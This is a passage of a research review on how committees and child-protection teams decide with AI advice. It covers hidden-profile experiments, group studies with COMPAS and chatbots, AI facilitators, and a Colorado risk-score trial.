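### Facts that only one member knows

The voting calculations leave out a main reason for holding a meeting, which is that members know different things. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, group tasks in which members can identify the best choice only if they share facts that each of them alone knows.

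In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students in groups of four to choose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. In 18 groups everyone read all the facts, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. The four members still had the complete list between them, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

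Discussion should have corrected this, but support for A fell slightly during the discussion. Afterward, members remembered more good points about the winner, most of which everyone had known at the start.

Stasser and Titus attribute the result to what members mention in discussion. People mention only part of what they know, and they favour facts that support their current preference. A fact is also more likely to come up if many members know it. If each member of a five-person committee has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30 per cent of the time, and a fact known to all five comes up 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent of the time.

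Everyone on the team knows a score that is shown on a shared screen. In the morning meeting, we would therefore expect the team to nearly always discuss the score of 17 and often miss what only one member has heard about the family. The score will also influence members' first preferences, and so which other facts they bring up.

Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, found that shared information influences a group mainly through the opinions its members form before the discussion. Their three-member groups estimated students' course grades from short descriptions. Facts that everyone had seen carried more weight in the group's estimate than facts only some had seen, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for members' earlier opinions. Members did not notice the effect, and the groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' own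 estimates. If AI advice works in the same way, it has most of its effect while members read it alone, and even a well-chaired discussion may come too late to counter it.

Time spent discussing the score isn't necessarily harmful. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), three-person groups also talked more about shared facts than unshared ones, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Discussing the score could do harm if it leaves no time for unshared information, which is more likely when a team has only minutes for each family.

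These experiments also suggest how AI could help. Software that gathers scattered facts into one accurate summary could turn a hidden profile into the easy version of the task, where 83 per cent of groups chose well. But the summary can include only facts in the records, not what a colleague heard on the telephone that morning.

### Majorities, first speakers and blame

Conformity means going along with others despite private doubts. In 25 of the groups that Stasser and Titus studied, three members initially favoured one candidate and the fourth favoured another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of these groups, and the other group chose someone nobody had backed.

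Persuasion may explain this as well as conformity does, since three people can offer more arguments than one. When the researchers arranged the facts to favour candidate B, the share of members who privately preferred B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. Some members had evidently changed their minds rather than just kept quiet about disagreeing.

An AI recommendation that every committee member sees can create a majority before anyone has spoken. A member who doubts it may then have to argue with colleagues who have already accepted it, while an official working alone can reject it without having to persuade anyone.

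All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts had at least two supporters of A from the start. Suppose that a committee of five also needs at least two members to start with the right answer to have a chance of choosing it. If members judge independently and are each right 70 per cent of the time, this happens in 97 per cent of cases. If the AI is wrong and each member copies it half the time, the figure falls to 57 per cent.

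The order of speaking can matter even when nobody feels pressure. Berger and colleagues review research, in their paper on the confirmation tree, in which early opinions influence later ones and commit a group to a wrong choice. An AI recommendation can start this process before the first member speaks.

Suppose that the five members, each right 70 per cent of the time, announce their conclusions in turn without giving reasons, and that each wants to be right. The first privately disagrees with the AI, but she knows that it is right 75 per cent of the time, so she gives its answer. The second member realises that she would have given that answer whatever she thought, so he has learned nothing from her and faces the same choice. The others reason the same way, and the committee unanimously endorses the AI's answer. It is therefore right 75 per cent of the time, instead of the 83.7 per cent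 it would achieve by a majority vote on the members' own independent judgements.

Diffused responsibility is the tendency to feel less answerable for a result when others share the blame. It would probably lead each committee member to check the AI's output less carefully than an official who had to sign the decision alone, especially if the members can also blame the software. However, a committee has more people to do the checking. If a lone official would check half of all scores, five members who each checked 13 per cent, independently, would together cover about the same share. Diffusion would therefore have to cut individual effort by about three-quarters before the committee checked fewer cases. This advantage disappears if all five skip the same cases, as they might when the score looks unremarkable. This prediction has less evidence behind it than the others because the hidden-profile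 experiments tested how people share information, not blame.

### How talking could expose a wrong answer

Suppose the AI is wrong and an official deciding alone has a 20 per cent chance of noticing. On a committee of five, each member independently has the same chance. If they vote without talking, and everyone who misses the error follows the AI, the committee overrules it only when at least three members notice, which happens 6 per cent of the time. If any member who notices can prove the error to the others, only one needs to notice, and the chance of overruling the AI is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent.

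Much therefore depends on whether a member can show the others that the software is wrong. If it has mixed up two children with the same surname, anyone who opens the file can prove it. But if the risk score is too high for a particular family, a member who disagrees can offer only their own judgement. Stasser and Titus limited their theory to questions like the second, where no agreed reasoning leads to one clearly correct answer.

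Discussion can also combine facts that mean little separately. One social worker might know that the four old reports all came from a neighbour feuding with the family. Another might know that the software counts reports regardless of who made them. They have good reason to distrust the 17 only once they combine these facts. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) uses a mathematical model of groups that exchange evidence before voting, and finds that discussion reliably reduces the loss from leaving such facts unconnected.

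In some of Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, which mostly involved nine people and five pieces of evidence, discussion made the majority less accurate. Each time, a few pieces of evidence had gained too much influence. This could happen when members shared little but readily absorbed whatever they heard, or when some evidence was much easier to pass on or take in than the rest. A score from 1 to 20, for example, is much easier to pass on and take in than a social worker's unease about how a father answered a question. Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussion in which every member contributes substantially and no piece of evidence is privileged.

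Disagreement alone may not bring out the missing facts. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better when the facts had divided their members between the two weaker candidates. But 12 per cent of those groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups whose facts all pointed towards B. This difference could be due to chance.

How well the members know each other may matter more. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers tended to add up their opinions, and did best when everyone had the same clues. Groups that included acquaintances did best when important clues were scattered among members, and groups made up entirely of acquaintances tended to pool what they knew. A parole board whose members have sat together for years may therefore be better placed to find a fact that contradicts an AI's score than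 a child-protection team whose membership changes daily.

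## What do experiments with groups show?

Groups followed wrong AI advice more often than people working alone in one experiment, and less often in another. Later researchers added a chatbot to the group's discussion. This often changed what groups talked about or how they felt about the meeting, but it clearly improved their decisions only when the researchers had given the chatbot every relevant fact. All the participants were students or paid online volunteers, so none of this evidence comes from public committees at work.

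### Guessing who will reoffend

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people who worked alone with 92 small groups. Participants judged whether real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. They saw eight facts about each defendant, including age, race and criminal record, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that several American states have used. The researchers converted the 1-to-10 score into a statement that the defendant would or would not reoffend.

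The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They practised on other cases with feedback, then judged six cases for a bonus of $0.40 per correct answer. Group members saw the AI's prediction together with the case, discussed it in a chatroom and had to agree on one answer. The researchers drew cases from a set of 30, and COMPAS was right on 56.7 per cent of that set.

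| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Correct about Black defendants | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Correct about White defendants | about 62% | 58.7% |

Groups showed more over-reliance and less under-reliance, and the two differences almost cancelled out. Groups did 13 points better than individuals when the AI was right and 15 points worse when it was wrong, so their expected advantage was:

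0.567 × 13 − 0.433 × 15 = 0.9 points

The actual difference in accuracy, 2.5 points, could easily be due to chance. But if groups had treated an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time in the same way, their advantage over individuals would have been 0.8 × 13 − 0.2 × 15 = 7.4 points. Groups and individuals were therefore similarly accurate in large part because COMPAS did poorly on these cases.

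If three people each followed wrong advice 53 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and decided by majority vote, they would follow it as a group about 54 per cent of the time. The actual groups followed it 68 per cent of the time, which suggests that discussion pushed them towards the AI. The comparison is rough, because the groups needed unanimity and some cases were harder than others.

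The chat logs show how that could happen. Many groups began by discussing the AI's prediction. Some members cited it to support their own view, and others used it to end a disagreement. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." An AI can be a useful tie-breaker if members vote before they see its answer, but these members had seen the prediction before they formed an opinion, so it could influence both sides of a disagreement and then settle it.

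Groups sometimes overruled the AI, and when they were right to, they were more confident than individuals (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect this happens when one member disagrees strongly. In one group, a member pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others soon agreed. When everyone was unsure, groups seemed more likely to go along with the AI.

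The result on fairness is encouraging, but groups and individuals reliably differed on only one of five measures of fair decisions. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly predicted that 44.4 per cent of the Black defendants would, compared with 11.1 per cent of the White ones. On the measure that differed, individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while for groups the gap was under 2 points. The other four measures included a comparison of defendants who were identical except for race.

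Participants also divided the credit or blame for each answer. Group members gave the AI more of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but no more of the blame for wrong ones. This is weak evidence that committees won't use software to avoid blame, because these volunteers had little to fear from a mistake.

The experiment had no groups without AI, so it cannot show whether COMPAS helped or harmed group decisions. In a separate pilot, people without AI were right 47.5 per cent of the time, which suggests that COMPAS helped individuals. The comparison between groups and individuals was also less controlled than planned. Each group was supposed to have three members, but 43 of the 92 had shrunk to two, and 22 of the 93 individuals had been waiting for a group that never formed.

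### Logic puzzles, and when to talk

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 46 master's students 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles. The students thought they were using a chatbot, but the researchers had written its answers and explanations in advance. Thirteen of the 19 answers (68 per cent) were correct. The researchers made the first nine correct to build trust and put all six errors among the last ten.

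Every student first had a minute to answer privately. Then 22 of them saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide alone. The rest worked in groups of four, under one of two arrangements:

- **AI first:** members saw the AI's answer, then discussed the puzzle for two minutes.
- **Talk first:** members discussed the puzzle for one minute and agreed on an answer, then had one minute to consider the AI's answer.

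| | Before discussion or AI | After discussion alone | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first groups | 58% | – | 79% |
| Talk-first groups | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| Students alone with the AI | – | – | 69% |

With AI, both kinds of group finished above the AI's own 68 per cent, but neither lead was large enough to rule out chance, so the results don't establish complementarity. The talk-first groups' result is more interesting because they reached only 58 per cent without AI.

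The samples were tiny. Natali and colleagues report six groups in all, but their statistical tests include 57 answers from AI-first groups and 76 from talk-first groups, which would mean three and four groups, or seven in all. With either total, one unusually able student could have changed the result. The gap between 79 and 75 per cent is less than one puzzle per group.

This result does not show that committees should see the AI's answer before they talk. The talk-first groups started 8 points lower and gained slightly more (25 points against 21). They also had one minute to weigh the AI's answer, while the AI-first groups had two. A fair test would give both the same time with the AI and use far more groups.

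The study also does not test whether people should form an opinion before they see AI advice, because all the students formed one first. It varied only whether the discussion came before or after the AI's answer. The voting example in which five members vote first and use the AI only for close splits therefore still rests only on arithmetic.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often people changed a right first answer to a wrong final one after wrong advice. Group members did this less often than students working alone. Groups that talked before seeing the AI's advice did it less often than groups that saw the advice first, but they also stuck more often to a wrong answer when the AI was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that a group that has just reached agreement is reluctant to reopen the question, especially with a minute left.

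Part of that difference may come from how the first answer was measured. In talk-first groups, it was the answer the group agreed on after discussion. In AI-first groups, the researchers calculated it from the members' private answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Groups are probably less likely to change an answer that four people have just argued over than an average that none of them has seen.

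### Why did one set of groups resist the AI better?

The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Chiang and colleagues counted every final answer that matched wrong advice, including mistakes that people would have made anyway. In their pilot, people who never saw the AI gave the same answer as COMPAS 42 per cent of the time. Natali and colleagues counted only cases in which someone started with the right answer and abandoned it. A group could do badly on one measure and well on the other.

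The AI's accuracy does not explain the difference. The puzzle groups' AI was right more often (68 per cent against 57 per cent), so if people trusted more accurate AI more, those groups should have been misled more easily.

The puzzle groups were larger than the groups that judged defendants, which can explain why they did better, since more people have more chances to catch a mistake. But the groups that judged defendants also did worse than individuals, and size can't explain that, because even a pair should do better than one person.

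A better explanation is that the puzzle answers could be checked. A student can show the others why the AI's answer to a puzzle is wrong, but nobody can show that a defendant with two convictions won't reoffend. The students had also committed to a private answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the people judging defendants saw the prediction from the start.

The groups also differed socially. The puzzle solvers were students on the same degree course who met in person, while the others were anonymous strangers typing to each other. None of these experiments changed one condition while holding the rest constant, so we can only guess which matters most. If it is whether the group can check the advice, committees are most likely to be misled by predictions, which they can't check when they decide. Risk scores are predictions of this kind, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a child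 will come to harm.

### A chatbot on the selection committee

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on a hidden profile, the same type of task as Stasser and Titus's choice of a student president. Students acted as an airline's personnel committee and chose one of four pilots, each with ten attributes. The best pilot, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad.

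Each person had ten minutes to memorise 24 of the 40 facts. Everyone got the same 16, which made Gamma look poor, plus eight that nobody else on the committee had. The members then talked face to face for up to half an hour and earned a bonus if they chose correctly.

Some of the 81 teams had a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. In one version, Alex had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the other, it replaced the third member, had only that person's 24 facts, and recommended a weaker candidate. The researchers did not tell the teams how many facts Alex had.

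| | No AI | Alex with all 40 facts | Alex with 24 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 teams of three | 28 teams of three | 28 teams of two |
| Scattered facts that came up in discussion | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that accepted Alex's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

The fully informed chatbot more than doubled the share of teams that chose Gamma. Teams without AI nearly always picked a candidate whom at least one member had preferred beforehand, while teams with the fully informed chatbot often chose one whom nobody had favoured.

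This still falls some way short of complementarity. The researchers checked that the fully informed Alex recommended Gamma, so any team that followed its recommendation would have been right. Nearly a third of the teams chose someone else. Discussion made those decisions worse than the software's, though the teams had no way of knowing that Alex had all the facts.

Teams with the partly informed Alex chose no better than teams with no AI. Most rejected its bad recommendation, but many then chose another weak candidate. All eight teams that chose Gamma had a member who had favoured Gamma before the discussion. The teams that didn't choose Gamma had access to all the information they needed, because Alex would list its facts when asked. Teams with the partly informed Alex asked it to repeat its facts more often than other teams did, and discussed them at length, but didn't make better choices.

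*AI as a Team Member*, the University of Mannheim's summary of the study, attributes this to trust. According to the summary, people believe information from an AI only if they can check it against what they know. At least one person on the team had memorised each fact from the fully informed Alex, but the partly informed Alex had eight facts that nobody could confirm. The teams did trust the partly informed version less (3.21 against 3.47 on a five-point scale).

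That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot isolate it. The partly informed Alex also gave wrong advice, and teams may have distrusted it for that reason. Those teams also had two people instead of three, which changes how a discussion works. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test a chatbot that recommends the correct option but relies on facts the team cannot verify.

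The partly informed Alex is the more realistic comparison for public committees, because child-protection software also lacks facts that only the social workers know, and its users often can't tell what it is missing.

### More facts, same choice

An AI can also help group members share their facts when it has none of its own. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a large sporting event. Each member saw only some of the facts, and these favoured the city of Myloria, although the full list favoured Eldoron. The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice by text.

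The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no help, a brief reminder to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitator was another participant rather than a professional. The AI posted a message every 90 seconds to draw people out and keep track of pros and cons. Neither type of facilitator had any facts about the cities, and the researchers did not ask the AI to suggest a decision.

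| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed at least one fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Group would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts it had mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups with the AI facilitator brought up about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. The AI seems to have done this by calling on quiet members by name. It addressed someone directly in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators, who may have found doing so awkward. Participants rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out and combining information, but also more distracting.

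The extra facts did not lead to better choices. If anything, the AI groups chose Eldoron less often than the groups with no help, though the differences among the groups could be due to chance.

The last row of the table suggests why. Alsobay and colleagues worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had scored the facts that came up, with +1 for every good point and −1 for every bad one. Most groups with no help had mentioned enough facts to find the best city this way, and the AI's three extra facts barely changed the share of groups that could. Groups mainly lacked a sound way of using the facts. They gave information about Myloria, the city everyone had liked at the start, nearly twice as much weight as information about Eldoron.

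That fits the older finding that shared facts influence groups through the opinions members form before they meet. It also means a public body should not judge a facilitation tool by how many people spoke or how many points they raised, because those figures can improve while the decisions stay the same.

Some features of the experiment may have hidden a benefit. Participants received a flat payment, so they had no financial reason to choose well, and ten minutes may have been too little time to both share facts and think about them. The study also used GPT-4o to count which facts came up, so the count may contain errors.

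### Feeling included

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 879 people in groups of three to divide money among charities, a task with no correct answer. Each group did this three times, with a different set of three charities and five minutes of text discussion each time. The money was real, $7,200 in total, and groups whose members agreed more had more say in where it went.

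In one part of the study, 68 groups tried three AI models as facilitators. In the other, 225 groups tried two styles of AI facilitation and a round without a facilitator. In one style, the AI summarised the discussion, and in the other it asked questions when it detected a problem, such as a group agreeing without giving reasons.

Neither style significantly increased agreement, but scores could hardly have risen because the typical group already reached the maximum of 100 by the end of its discussion. The result is therefore weak evidence about councils or panels whose members start with very different views and have no reward for agreeing.

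But the facilitators did change where the money went. The average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. On a council grant budget of £1 million, 5.5 points would be £55,000.

Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the facilitators kept restating the splits that participants proposed. One person might have typed an unusual proposal and forgotten it, but the restatement showed it to everyone again with the apparent backing of a neutral party. This would be a form of anchoring. However, the explanation comes from reading the transcripts, and the researchers had not planned in advance to analyze individual charities. The task had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the new allocations were worse. It is still troubling that the members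 did not choose this influence and probably did not notice it.

Participants, especially those who cared most about the result, preferred discussions with an AI facilitator. A common reason they gave was that the AI made sure everyone was heard. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion", because the number of messages from each member was about as uneven with a facilitator as without one. Members also wrote slightly fewer messages in total, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

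"Illusion" may be too strong, because message counts show who spoke but not whether anyone took notice. A member whose single point appears in the AI's summary may have had more influence than usual, and may be right to feel included. But participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that a tool has made a meeting more equal, and a public body that surveyed its members after a trial would have received mostly positive answers.

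### What would stronger models change?

The systems in these studies range from a conventional risk score to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and, in the charity study, smaller and faster models from late 2025. Current models are considerably more capable, so a chatbot that gets a third of its logic puzzles wrong is no longer representative of good chatbots.

A group's tendency to follow the AI would do less harm on average if the AI were more accurate. If the groups that judged defendants had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy would have been about 10 percentage points higher than that of individuals. They would still have gone along with 68 per cent of the AI's errors. Those errors might be harder to spot, and members who rarely find a mistake may stop checking.

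The partly informed Alex gave its teams bad advice because the researchers had withheld 16 of the 40 facts. A more capable model that counted the same good and bad points would have recommended the same weak candidates. Alex might have done better by asking the two people what they knew before it recommended anyone, or by warning them that its information was incomplete. Either would change how the AI takes part in a meeting, and the team would still have to supply the missing facts.

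The sporting-event experiment suggests a more promising use for AI, which is to add up the facts raised in a group's discussion. The groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city 23 per cent of the time, but would have chosen it 63 per cent of the time if they had added up those facts themselves. A capable model could do this from the transcript. However, it is unclear whether groups would accept the answer, and real committees seldom agree on how much each fact should count.

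More capable models may also be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, did research beforehand and could win a £1,000 bonus. The experts were still less persuasive after coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

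These conversations were designed to change someone's mind, whereas a committee has other members who can object. Persuasiveness would also help a group whenever the AI is right. Teams with the fully informed Alex might have chosen Gamma more often if its arguments had been more persuasive. But a persuasive AI could make a wrong recommendation just as convincing. The puzzle groups' main defence against a wrong answer was that a member could show the others it was wrong, which is rarely possible on a parole board.

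The AI's advantage in those experiments seems to have come from producing more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, the coached experts matched it. In the charity study, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three people wrote about 100 in total. Shorter messages from the AI might therefore give members more opportunity to disagree with it.

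## Did a risk score improve the decisions of child-protection teams?

Seeing a risk score probably improved the decisions of child-protection teams in one Colorado county. When teams could see the score, the children they discussed later had fewer of the hospital visits that often go with abuse or neglect. Yet the teams investigated no more families than without it, and did not favour high-scoring families when choosing whom to investigate. This evidence comes from professionals deciding about real families. They decide in teams in two Colorado counties, while call screeners and supervisors decide elsewhere.

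### How the score enters the meeting

The trial by Grimon and Mills took place in Larimer County, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). At the morning meeting, someone first reads the caller's whole account aloud. Another member, usually the supervisor, then looks up the case in the tool and reads the scores to the group. The screen lists a score for every child in the household but shows the highest most prominently, so a family whose children score 15, 16 and 17 appears as a 17. The team then talks until everyone agrees on what to do.

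The predicted chance of foster care within two years is below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, about 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. A child who scores 20 is more than three times as likely to enter foster care as one who scores 15, though the two scores look close. The screen also shows these percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

The developers fitted the model, a form of logistic regression, to about 500,000 records of children reported between 2010 and 2014. It uses several hundred facts, but most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. It leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. It also leaves out the new allegation, so the bruise on the seven-year-old's arm in the earlier example would not have affected his score of 17. The team could look up nearly everything the model uses, so the score gave them a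 summary rather than new facts.

Grimon and Mills report that the model has an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.76. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of children, one who later entered foster care and one who did not, the model ranks the first as being at higher risk 76 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, and a perfect model 100. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks children. Even among those with a score of 20, slightly more than half are not expected to enter foster care within two years.

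### Fewer hospital visits

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned whole households to have a visible score or not, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Where a score was available, the teams wrote it in their notes at least 73 per cent of the time.

Grimon and Mills counted six types of hospital visit, starting 30 days after the report to exclude medical checks that the investigation prompted.

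| Type of visit | Per 1,000 children without the tool | Per 1,000 children with the tool | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | 474 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | 132 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency visit that better care might have avoided | 137 | 121 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 79 | 45 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | 10 | −34% | 0.142 |
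| Maltreatment recorded by the hospital | 12 | 10 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six figures fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The fact that all six fell is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one visit can count in several rows. For example, a child who arrives by ambulance with a broken arm counts in the first two rows.

To combine the six, Grimon and Mills built a harm index. For each type of visit, they measured how far a child's count was from the average:

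standardised count = (child's count − average count) ÷ standard deviation

The index averages the six standardised counts and is scaled so that children whose cases were handled without the tool have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of how much children typically differ) of 1. With the tool, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher than those who did not, so the improvement is about a ninth of that gap.

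This result only just passes the test, and it depends partly on how the index combines the visits. Grimon and Mills chose the six types of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. Their index gives rare visits for maltreatment as much weight as common emergency visits. When they instead counted separate visits of any of these types, the fall was 13 per cent, with a p-value of 0.100.

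The improvement was concentrated among the children who came to the most harm. About 15 in 1,000 children without the tool ended up in the worst 1 per cent of the index, compared with about 6 in 1,000 with it (p = 0.004), a difference of about 20 children. Scores in this worst group ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean, extreme enough to account for the whole average effect. If staying out of the group lowered a child's index by about six standard deviations, the average would fall by 0.0088 × 6 = 0.05 standard deviations. However, Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison, and it involves only about 47 children across both groups.

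Two checks make it less likely that chance or a change in parents' behaviour explains the result. Parents took their children to hospital about as often overall, so they had probably not become more reluctant to seek care. The tool was also temporarily unavailable for 11 per cent of the children who should have had a visible score, and those children did no better than the group without visible scores.

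### Different families, not more of them

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of the children whether or not they had the tool. In both groups, that share was roughly the same across the range of risk scores.

This could mean that the teams ignored the score, but there are good reasons not to decide by the score alone. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. If the caller describes something that is not legally abuse or neglect, the team should not investigate, even if the family has a long history. Investigators had also visited 30 per cent of the top-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

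Teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate later had a harm index 0.06 lower than those whom teams without the tool decided not to investigate, although the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children investigated when teams had the tool, compared with 6 per cent when they did not. Investigators did not normally know the score, so they probably did not find more injuries just by looking harder.

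Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams sent investigators to children in greater danger and that the visits protected them. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the visits worked extremely well. Harm fell by 0.06 among the 70 per cent of children who were not investigated, which lowers the average for all children by 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042. Random assignment meant that both groups faced similar dangers at the start, so that harm must have belonged to children whom the teams now chose to investigate. But average harm among all children fell by 0.05, so the visits would have had to prevent all of that harm and slightly more. Both estimates have wide margins of error and are also consistent with less effective visits, but there is little direct evidence on how much an investigation protects a child.

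### What the teams talked about

Timestamps on the teams' notes show no significant change in how long they discussed a family with the score. If the score saved any time, the teams spent about as much time using it.

The content of the notes differed slightly when teams saw a risk score. Grimon and Mills used software to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether the team had seen a score. The AUC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so the notes were mostly similar with or without a score.

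Grimon and Mills then searched the notes for particular words. When teams had the tool, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). They suggest that teams asked what had changed because the score was based on the past. In the earlier example of two families who both scored 17, asking this would have revealed that the violent partner had returned.

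This is plausible, but notes are an incomplete record of a conversation. Writing that a score was high because of "prior history" would also raise the word count, even if the team gave the child's present situation no more thought.

The benefit came almost entirely from complex cases. The harm index was about 0.1 lower with the tool when the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark, and no different when they did not. The pattern was similar for discussions of 15 minutes or more, which made up about a quarter of the total, but the contrast with shorter discussions is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The index was about 0.3 lower with the tool for children with a recent hospital visit of a worrying kind.

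A summary of the records may be most useful when the records are long and confusing. However, even without the tool, children in simpler cases came to less harm, which left less room for improvement. The trial did not assign the length of discussions, so it cannot show that longer discussions made the score useful.

### Corrections and small numbers

Grimon and Mills reported a 29 per cent fall in child injuries in their January 2025 draft, then revised it to 21 per cent in February 2026. They also corrected two other results. Earlier drafts had found that teams with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate children with high scores, because the analysis included 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups that never used the tool. A software error had also made the reductions in health disparities look highly significant.

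Without the tool, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, all had a higher harm index than other children. After the correction, the gaps were still 50 to 80 per cent smaller with the tool, but none of these reductions is statistically significant.

The evidence on who gets investigated is somewhat better. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when teams had it. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and when Grimon and Mills divided them by score and by whether teams had access to the tool, the smallest group had 23.

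The trial covers one county, which is 92 per cent white, has above-average incomes and investigates a smaller share of reports than most of the country. It is also part of a research programme partly led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team developed the tool. That link could bias the findings, but the corrections offer some reassurance because they made the findings less impressive.

Teams handled every case in the trial, so the trial does not show whether a social worker deciding alone would have benefited as much from the score. Larger teams may have used the score more fairly, because some gaps between groups of children narrowed more when more people were present. But the agency did not assign team size at random, and the overall benefit did not clearly differ between small and large teams.

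### Would the score have chosen better alone?

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone, but the paper's estimates are less conclusive.

Grimon and Mills imagined a rule that investigates the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They applied it to the children whose teams had no tool, and filled in what they could not observe:

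| | The rule would investigate | The rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The team investigated | Harm is known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| The team did not investigate | Assume a visit would have reduced harm by a fixed amount | Harm is known |

The assumption in the top right is that every visit the rule would have cancelled was unnecessary, which favours the algorithm. Even so, the teams with the tool did slightly better than the rule for any realistic benefit from a visit, though the difference is not statistically significant. The algorithm's true performance would probably be worse than this best case, so the result suggests complementarity but does not establish it.

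The rule is also weak because it ranks families by their history and does not use the allegation. Software that could read the caller's account might choose better, but this comparison did not test such software.

On fairness the difference is clearer. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without the tool.

An agency could instead leave most decisions to the team but require an investigation above a certain score. In Larimer County, this rule would have helped teams working without the tool, because children who scored 20 but were not investigated had a harm index almost 0.6 above average. For teams with the tool, the index for such children was only 0.1 above average, so the rule would have helped little. That comparison is based on few children (p = 0.070).

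### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied how teams in Douglas County, also in Colorado, talk about a risk score. They analysed transcripts of 41 recorded team meetings, covering 207 reports. Only randomly selected teams could see a score, which was of the same kind as Larimer's.

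The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with a range of 1 to 40 minutes. They took about three minutes to review the family's history, four and a half to go through the new report and three to deliberate. They looked at the score only after deliberating.

When the risk score agreed with a team's view, the team moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned the score. When it disagreed, members gave reasons to discount it, and these were often good. They pointed out that the software did not account for the current allegation, or that the family already had a social worker. One team kept its decision not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the old concerns had already been investigated. This resembles selective adherence, although a team should sometimes reject a score when it has information the software lacks.

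Scores in the middle had little effect. One member called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

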